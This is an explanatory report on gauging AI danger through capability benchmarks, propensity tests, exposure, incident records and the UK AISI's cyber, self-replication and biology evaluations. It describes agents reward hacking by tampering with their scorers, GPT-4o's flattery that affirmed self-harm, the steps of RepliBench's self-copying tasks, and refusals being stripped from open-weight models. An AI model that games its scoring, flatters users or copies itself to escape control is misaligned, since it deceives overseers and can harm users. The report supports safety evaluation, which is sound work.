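# Measuring AI Capability and Measuring AI Harm as Guides to How Dangerous AI Is

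## The steps between what an AI system can do and the harm that results

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Researchers track these abilities by giving each new system the same sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and publishing the scores. A plot of the best systems' scores from year to year is called a capability series. No series of the same quality exists for harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, concluded that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remains limited for most risks.

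Part of the difference comes from how much work each method takes. A benchmark runs automatically and works on almost any system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compares benchmarks with the alternatives. Red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behavior, and uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI, give a fuller picture. But they take far more work, and their results go out of date when the next model appears. Reports of real events were too scarce for robust statistics.

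Capability therefore often serves as a proxy for danger. AI developers publish safety frameworks that state what they will do as their systems grow more capable, and the thresholds in these frameworks are typically levels of capability. Murray, Quarks and colleagues object in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) that a company which does not measure risk cannot know how much its precautions reduce it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 50% for tracking risk and advised the company to monitor more than capabilities.

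### Capability, propensity, exposure and risk

A capability is a task that a system can perform and how well it performs it under given conditions. A dangerous-capability result is the outcome of testing a system for a skill that could do serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. A low score on such a test is only limited reassurance because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), tests cannot yet rule out a particular harmful capability.

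A successful test of a skill gives little idea of when the system would use it, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. The propensity that matters for judging danger is how often a system does something harmful when it is able to and nobody has asked it to.

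Capability and propensity also need different mathematics. In standard test theory, the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is ability, b is difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability always raises the chance of success, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) therefore models propensity by multiplying two such curves, σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)), and rescaling the product to peak at 1. Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. One test item offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, $15. A reckless system chooses the 1% chance of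 $500 and an over-cautious one chooses the certain $10, although both may be able to calculate the average payoffs.

Their experiments predicted behavior better from capability and propensity together than from either alone, so two systems with equal capability scores can differ in how dangerous they are. The evidence comes from mild traits, though, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, which the researchers induced through instructions. Romero and colleagues have since extended the method to 28 traits, including need for power. To check the new test items, they tested whether a second AI model, given only an item and the scoring guide, would recover the interval its designers intended. The model matched both limits of the interval exactly in 30.5% of cases and came within one level on both in 83.2%. These results do not measure any system's actual tendencies.

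Developers can miss a harmful tendency when they lack tests for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect how strongly its model GPT-4o tended to flatter users. The model affirmed unhealthy behavior in some users, including self-harm, though no dangerous skill was involved.

Exposure is the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. A safeguard is any measure that stops a capability from being used for harm, such as refusals, monitoring or restricted access. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows how exposure changes the reading of a safeguard test. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from the developer Anthropic, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic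 ones. The researchers multiplied each failure rate by how often such requests appear in a set of real chatbot conversations, which gave about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 for hate and toxicity. The refusal rates are less than three percentage points apart, but by this estimate the safeguard fails about seven times as often in use for hate and toxicity as for self-harm.

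Harm is the injury, loss or disruption that results, and risk combines its likelihood with its severity. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration limit that specifies severity, rate and exposure. Failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI safety benchmarks rarely specify all three. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of tests passed or failed, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity.

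### Incidents and hazards

The best-known definitions of a harmful event come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, list four kinds of harm:

- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
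- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. An AI hazard is one that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". If an AI agent (a system that acts on a computer with little supervision) deletes a hospital's live patient records, that is an incident. If a technician stops the agent just before the deletion, that is a hazard, because the OECD counts near misses as hazards.

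Definitions of "incident" and "hazard" vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Safety engineers use "hazard" to mean any potential source of harm, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) does, so a dangerous skill can be a hazard before anything has happened. Totals for the same year can therefore differ depending on which definitions the compilers adopted.

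### The chain from capability to perceived risk

Between a test score and a judgment of danger lie several steps, and each has its own kind of record.

| Link | What it consists of | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the system can do under test conditions | Benchmarks; dangerous-capability tests |
| Access | Who can use the system, and with what tools and permissions | Figures on adoption and use |
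| Attempts | How often people try to do harm with it, or how often it acts harmfully unasked | Developers' misuse reports; propensity tests; logs of unauthorized agent behavior |
| Safeguards | The share of attempts that refusals, monitoring or restrictions stop | Red-teaming; refusal tests |
| Success | The chance that a remaining attempt works, with AI and without | Uplift studies |
| Harm | The damage from each success | Police, medical and insurance statistics, where they identify AI as a cause |
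| Record | The chance that the event enters a database | Incident databases, which show harm and reporting mixed together |
| Perceived risk | How dangerous people believe AI to be | Surveys, forecasts and decisions |

The middle of the table resembles Murray and colleagues' model of deliberate misuse. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it. They treat a capability as only the source of the risk. For an agent acting on its own, the number of attempts depends instead on exposure, which is how many occasions it has to do harm, and propensity, which is the fraction of those occasions on which it does.

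Some records reflect more than one step. A developer's misuse report counts the attempts it noticed on its own service, so the count depends on detection as well as on what users tried. The count in an incident database depends on the reporting probability, the chance that an event is recorded. The OECD's monitor draws on news coverage, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the listed events are likely only a subset of those that occur.

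### An invented example: 1,000 attempts a year

A small calculation shows how much the middle links matter. All of its numbers are invented. People make 1,000 attempts a year at some harmful act, such as breaking into company networks. A share a of the attempts uses AI. Safeguards block a share b of that use, and the people they block carry on without AI. An attempt succeeds with probability p0 without AI and p1 with it. Then:

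Successes = 1,000 × [(1 − a(1 − b))p0 + a(1 − b)p1]

The same expression can take a shorter form:

Successes = 1,000 × [p0 + a(1 − b)(p1 − p0)]

Here p1 − p0 is the uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to complete the task with the AI than with the tools they already had. The share of attempts in which the person gets help from AI is a(1 − b). AI's contribution to harm is the product of these two terms and the number of attempts.

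| Case | a | b | p0 | p1 | Successes | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | n/a | 1% | n/a | 10 | 0 |
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1% | 2% | 11 | 1 |
| Better AI, all else equal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1% | 4% | 13 | 3 |
| Better AI, stronger safeguards | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1% | 4% | 10.6 | 0.6 |
| Better AI, wider use | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1% | 4% | 19 | 9 |

When p1 doubles from 2% to 4%, harm can end up slightly below its starting level or far above it. A capability test would give identical results in the last three rows. The doubling triples the uplift, from one percentage point to three, so harm stays constant only if the share of attempts that AI assists falls to a third of its starting value. If a is 0.2, safeguards would have to block about 83% of the AI use instead of 50%.

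A single year's count of successes also could not distinguish 11 from 13, because chance alone moves a yearly total of 11 by about three in either direction. Changes in reporting can mislead too. If 30% of the successes at the starting point reach a database, it records about 3. If safeguards then improve as in the fourth row while reporting rises to 60%, the database records about 6, twice as many as before, even though harm fell that year.

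The example holds the number of attempts fixed, but in practice that number may change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates the cost of AI-enabled cyberattacks, separates the success rate of existing attackers from that of the extra attempts AI brings in. At the most demanding levels of attack, it assumes that AI attracts less skilled newcomers, most of whom fail. Suppose newcomers add 500 attempts to the initial 1,000 and succeed 0.4% of the time. Successes rise from 11 to 13, but the success rate per attempt falls from 1.1% to under 0.9%, so anyone tracking only that rate would wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen.

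Murray and colleagues estimated how much AI adds to the risk of real cyberattacks in nine scenarios. The added risk was spread across the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and no single factor accounted for most of it in every scenario. The estimates are based on the judgment of experts and of AI models simulating experts, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

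### Leading indicators, lagging indicators and anchors

A risk indicator is a repeated measurement of dangerous skills, misuse, incidents or losses, all of which are closer to harm than general capability is. Leading indicators, such as dangerous-capability tests, move before harm occurs, while lagging indicators, such as injury counts, measure harm that has already occurred. Measurements early in the chain give more warning, but more can intervene between them and the harm, as the invented example shows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for dashboards of leading indicators that go beyond computing power and benchmark scores and include, where feasible, how widely organizations deploy autonomous agents in safety-relevant work. But many of the most informative indicators of how far AI has automated AI research are proprietary, so the leading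 developers are best placed to track them.

An indicator that gives useful warning of incidents in one setting can be misleading in another, so its predictive value has to be tested. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) compared two proposed warning measures with the incident rate one month later. The correlations were about 0.6 for a medium-sized organization and a little over 0.4 for a small one. For a large organization they were nearly −0.5, because the warning measures kept climbing after the incident rate had leveled off.

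The word "anchor" has two senses in this subject. A risk anchor is a fixed measurement, repeated over time, that people use to judge whether danger has grown. In psychology, anchoring is a bias in which people's estimates shift toward a number they saw first, even when that number is irrelevant. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1974 by spinning a rigged wheel of fortune in front of volunteers and then asking what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who had seen it stop at 65.

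A famous capability series could give people a steady point of comparison, but it may also anchor their estimates of danger to its own rate of growth. Unlike the random wheel in anchoring experiments, a capability score has some relevance to how dangerous AI is, so part of that influence may be justified. How much is justified depends on access, attempts and safeguards, which the score does not measure.

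## What general capability curves record and what they leave out

Two capability series get most of the attention. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, publishes the time horizon, which measures a system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

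### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results.

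The last step is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out. For each model, METR finds the S-shaped curve that best matches its successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula comes from standard test theory, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of 4 hours and β of 0.7 has a predicted success rate of 80% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 16-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour.

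The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours, because someone who already knows the project would need less time.

The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases that look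 equal on METR's chart.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, a benchmark tends to stop distinguishing between the best models within one to three years because they all score near the top. The ECI avoids this problem by combining scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing the scores of models tested on several of them. If the same models do well on benchmark A and badly on benchmark B, then B is harder, and a newer model's score on B can be placed on the same scale as an older model's score on A.

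The statistical model again resembles the one from standard test theory, so an AI model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that models count as capable if they do well on hard benchmarks, and benchmarks count as hard if capable models do badly on them. Neither value is set in advance, so the calculation estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, without using human completion times.

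Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it back into expected scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition for school students and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps the way the Celsius scale does. On that view, a rise from 150 to 160 on the ECI need not be the same improvement as a rise from 130 to 140, so a straight line on the ECI chart shows steady growth in the index but not necessarily in the underlying ability.

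### The course of both curves since 2023

| Series | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR 50% horizon | GPT-4: 3.5 minutes | GPT-5: 214 minutes | Claude Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours | Doubles about every 4 months |
| ECI | GPT-4: 125.8 | GPT-5: 150 | GPT-6 Astra: 167 | Rises about 14 points a year |

The original time-horizon paper found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up from 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives as 4 hours 50 minutes, rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March METR corrected a statistical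 mistake that had inflated some recent values by up to a fifth.

These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty in the newest values. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set contains few very long tasks and that the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. METR now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable with the tasks on its tracker.

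In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR released a revised time horizon chart on November 20, 2026. The revision adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but models were weaker where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

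The ECI has risen more steadily. OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own figure. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

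Naam's main argument is that both curves overstate what AI can do in real work. He estimates that, at 80% success, AI completes tasks about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI, after his own adjustments, and 9 minutes long inside Google. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Experts may do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which accounts for part of the gap but not all of it.

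At 50% success the gap looks smaller. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two to four hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with at least 16 hours on METR's tasks for a model METR tested in the spring. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may have chosen harder ones as the agents improved, so the company's figures could understate the improvement.

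### How the scoring of cheating changes the horizon

Some agents get credit for a task without doing it, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. METR calls this reward hacking and uses both software and manual searches to find suspicious runs. Human reviewers then decide how to score those runs.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how METR counted cheating. In June 2026 METR gave the model three time horizons: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The lowest counts cheating as failure and the highest counts it as success. METR did not consider these figures robust, and two of them are far beyond the 16-hour limit. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

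Strict scoring makes sense for a capability measure, since an agent that tampers with the scorer has not shown that it can do the task. But it can mislead anyone judging danger, because an agent that cheats more often gets a lower horizon even though its cheating is evidence of a harmful propensity. A dip in the curve could therefore come from worse behavior rather than weaker skills.

### What neither curve contains

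Apart from this accidental influence, propensity does not affect either number. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR (2026) states that it did not try to assess the model's alignment properties, meaning whether the model's behavior matches what its developers intend, and did not check whether Anthropic had complied with the thresholds in its own safety policy.

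General capability curves also leave out human intent, safeguards and access. A model could get the same score whether its developer releases it to everyone or only to ten vetted customers.

The number of users and the amount of use can also grow much faster than capability. At OpenAI, the work agents did per researcher per day rose about elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, while the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. If an agent had a fixed chance of doing something harmful in each hour of work, harmful acts would have risen by the same factor even if capability had not changed. Cost limits this kind of growth. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, which few outside users could afford.

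Capability curves also leave out defenders' use of the same skill. A model that finds a flaw in a program helps both the company that repairs the flaw and the intruder who exploits it, and the test score is the same in either case. Which of them gains more depends on who has access to the model first and how quickly companies install repairs.

The scores don't reflect severity either. METR scores a task as a success or a failure whether the software runs a game or a hospital. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. Almost none of the tasks involve other agents, scarce resources or mistakes with lasting consequences. Someone breaking into a network faces all three, since defenders respond and a single error can expose the intrusion. For such work, the time horizon probably overstates what an AI system could achieve.

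METR also cautions that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do every job. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR's chart is also not a complete list of the most capable models, because METR lacks the staff to test them all.

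### The case for treating the curves as evidence of danger

General capability still deserves some weight because many severe harms require it. A system too weak to help anyone with a task provides no uplift, however many users it has and however good or bad its safeguards are. Similarly, an agent acting on its own must be able to plan and recover from errors over many steps. METR's longer tasks test these skills, and its typical example is fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

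Capability scores are also leading indicators, because developers and outside evaluators can test a model before its release. This leaves time to strengthen safeguards if someone acts on the results.

The scores can also be compared across models. The ECI can rank two systems that were never tested on the same benchmark, and METR applies the same definition to models released years apart. Misuse reports and safeguard tests, by contrast, vary with each developer's methods and products.

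A rising general capability curve is a reason to expect that dangerous skills are rising too, and to test for them, as evaluators do with time horizons for cyberattack tasks. But it is a poor basis for estimating how advanced those skills are. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, and found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons.

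Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes a different objection, that 50% success is a low bar and leaves out reliability. This is a serious limitation for ordinary work, but it matters less for misuse, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Retries help less than that in practice. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, five attempts at each task raise the overall success rate from 50% to only about 66%, though an attacker who can switch to an easier target does better.

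### Why capability curves dominate public discussion

METR's chart has reached far beyond specialists. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes it as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the higher score. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, so it reaches governments too. The chart is easy to picture and share because it shows progress as a single rising line, measured in hours of human work.

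The supply of published results matters at least as much. The AI Index 2026, Stanford University's annual review of the field, tabulates the benchmark results that developers publish for their leading models. Most of the entries for capability benchmarks are filled in, while most of those for responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover subjects such as safety and fairness, are blank. A blank doesn't mean that the developer ran no test or that the model did badly. But nobody can plot a trend from missing results, so journalists, investors and officials who want a long-run chart can only use capability results.

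Developers have commercial reasons for this pattern, since a high capability score attracts customers while a safety score mostly invites criticism. They also control much of the evidence that could help readers interpret the curves. OpenAI has published monthly success rates from its own research work, and Google has released one comparable set. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data in 2026, but METR's published report on how much AI was speeding up the company's progress was heavily redacted. Naam says that Anthropic required METR to remove the most compelling evidence.

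## Tests of dangerous capabilities as a series over time

General capability curves do not show how advanced a model's dangerous skills are, so evaluators test some of those skills directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has repeated such tests on enough models to plot the results over time. AI developers also announce when a model reaches a danger threshold in their own safety frameworks, and these announcements form a second series that moves in steps.

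### Building a dangerous-capability test

Designers start with a threat scenario, work out which skills it would require, and write tasks that stand in for those skills. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a set of tests called RepliBench, which starts from the possibility that a model could copy itself across the internet. The model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), obtain computing power, copy itself onto the new machines and keep running there. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

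Some tasks isolate a single skill, while others imitate a whole operation. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. In biology, AISI asks models open-ended questions and has them write laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AI judges score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. AISI tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the scores.

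A raw score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. AISI's biology and chemistry question sets each contain more than 280 questions, and people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. For cyber tasks, AISI timed experts on over a third of the set and used experts' time estimates for the rest. It also sorts these tasks by the experience they require, from under a year (apprentice) to more than ten years (expert).

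Evaluators must also decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. Testing with them on shows what an ordinary user could get from the model, and turning them off shows what it could do for someone who has got past them. Because the two kinds of test measure different things, their results belong on separate curves.

The last ingredient is elicitation, evaluators' effort to draw out a model's best performance. Much of it goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model and raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also reached 25% success using about 13% as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) as before. A low score can therefore reflect a weak scaffold as well as a weak model.

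### Cyber tasks and their doubling time

Models' scores on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks have risen at every level of difficulty. In late 2023 models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. Two years later the best models succeeded on half, and in 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. By April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

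Small differences between these scores mean little. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives Mythos Preview 68.6% in AISI's next round of results, more than four points below its earlier score. Mythos Preview's leads over GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6%) in the same round are much larger.

AISI also applies METR's time-horizon method to cyber tasks, usually with an 80% success threshold instead of 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that each model gets 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable from year to year. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes.

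In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

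A separate series shows the same trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the safety research firm Lyptus Research tested models against ten professional security experts. The firm found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeed half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours.

| Series | Period | Doubling time |
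|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, estimate of November 2025 | Since early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, cyber, estimate of February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR, software, as AISI calculates it | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |

### Simulated attacks on whole networks

Isolated tasks leave out the hardest part of a real attack, which is chaining many steps together. AISI built a range called The Last Ones to test this. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting it to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The simulated company's defenses are weak, and nobody is watching for intruders.

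| Model | Reported | Complete attacks | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | n/a |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | n/a |

GPT-5.5's figure was 2 of 10 when Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) first reported it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol set a new record in July, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

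Ten runs are too few to reliably distinguish models of similar ability. Two models that each had a 45% chance of finishing would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time, so the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement on its own. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. This makes a real improvement more likely.

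Counting only complete attacks can also make steady progress look sudden. A model with a 90% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps, and no retries, would finish the attack 3% of the time. Raising that chance to 99% would raise the completion rate to 72%. The average number of steps completed rises more smoothly, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview.

In December AISI published results from a much harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Unlike The Last Ones, which contains weaknesses planted by its designers, Zero Energy has no planned route to the goal. The model starts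 without a login and has to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time and cost of a run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Both models tested their own hypotheses about the network and built tools to attack it, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

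The test was easier than AISI intended because a mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected internal services from the start. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, distinguishes starting with this access from breaking in from outside. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main defenses for stored passwords because it did not work well in the simulation. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI still called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could raise them.

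Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That judgment relies on both the test and the NCSC's knowledge of how poorly many networks are protected.

Results for the best models also help estimate when models without safeguards will have the same skills. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models to reach Astra's level during 2027. The lag is longer for complete attacks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 performed about as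 well as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Self-replication

The best model of early 2023 succeeded on fewer than 5% of attempts across 11 of RepliBench's 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%. They did best at the early stages of replication, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

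An average of 60% across separate tests does not mean a 60% chance of replicating. A model that succeeded at each of four stages 60% of the time, with no retries, would complete all four in 13% of attempts. It would also have to avoid detection throughout and carry out the real actions, which the tests simplify. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of any model trying to replicate without instructions.

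### Biology and chemistry

Models passed human experts earlier in biology than in cyber. PhD-level experts scored 38% on AISI's biology questions. Models scored about 40% below that baseline in 2022 and about 60% above it by 2025, which means their scores rose from roughly 23% to 61%. Chemistry scores were catching up quickly.

Written questions test knowledge, but a person in a laboratory also has to notice and correct mistakes. AISI therefore asks models to diagnose failed experiments. A model first beat the experts at this in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model did, the best by almost 90%. No model beat the experts on questions that include photographs, for example of bacteria growing in a dish, until mid-2025. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024.

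Models outscored PhDs on biology questions, but they were worse at some related skills than those scores would suggest. Designing a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, requires a model to find several DNA sequences and join them correctly. Models could find the sequences in online databases from a general description, but they often joined them in the wrong order.

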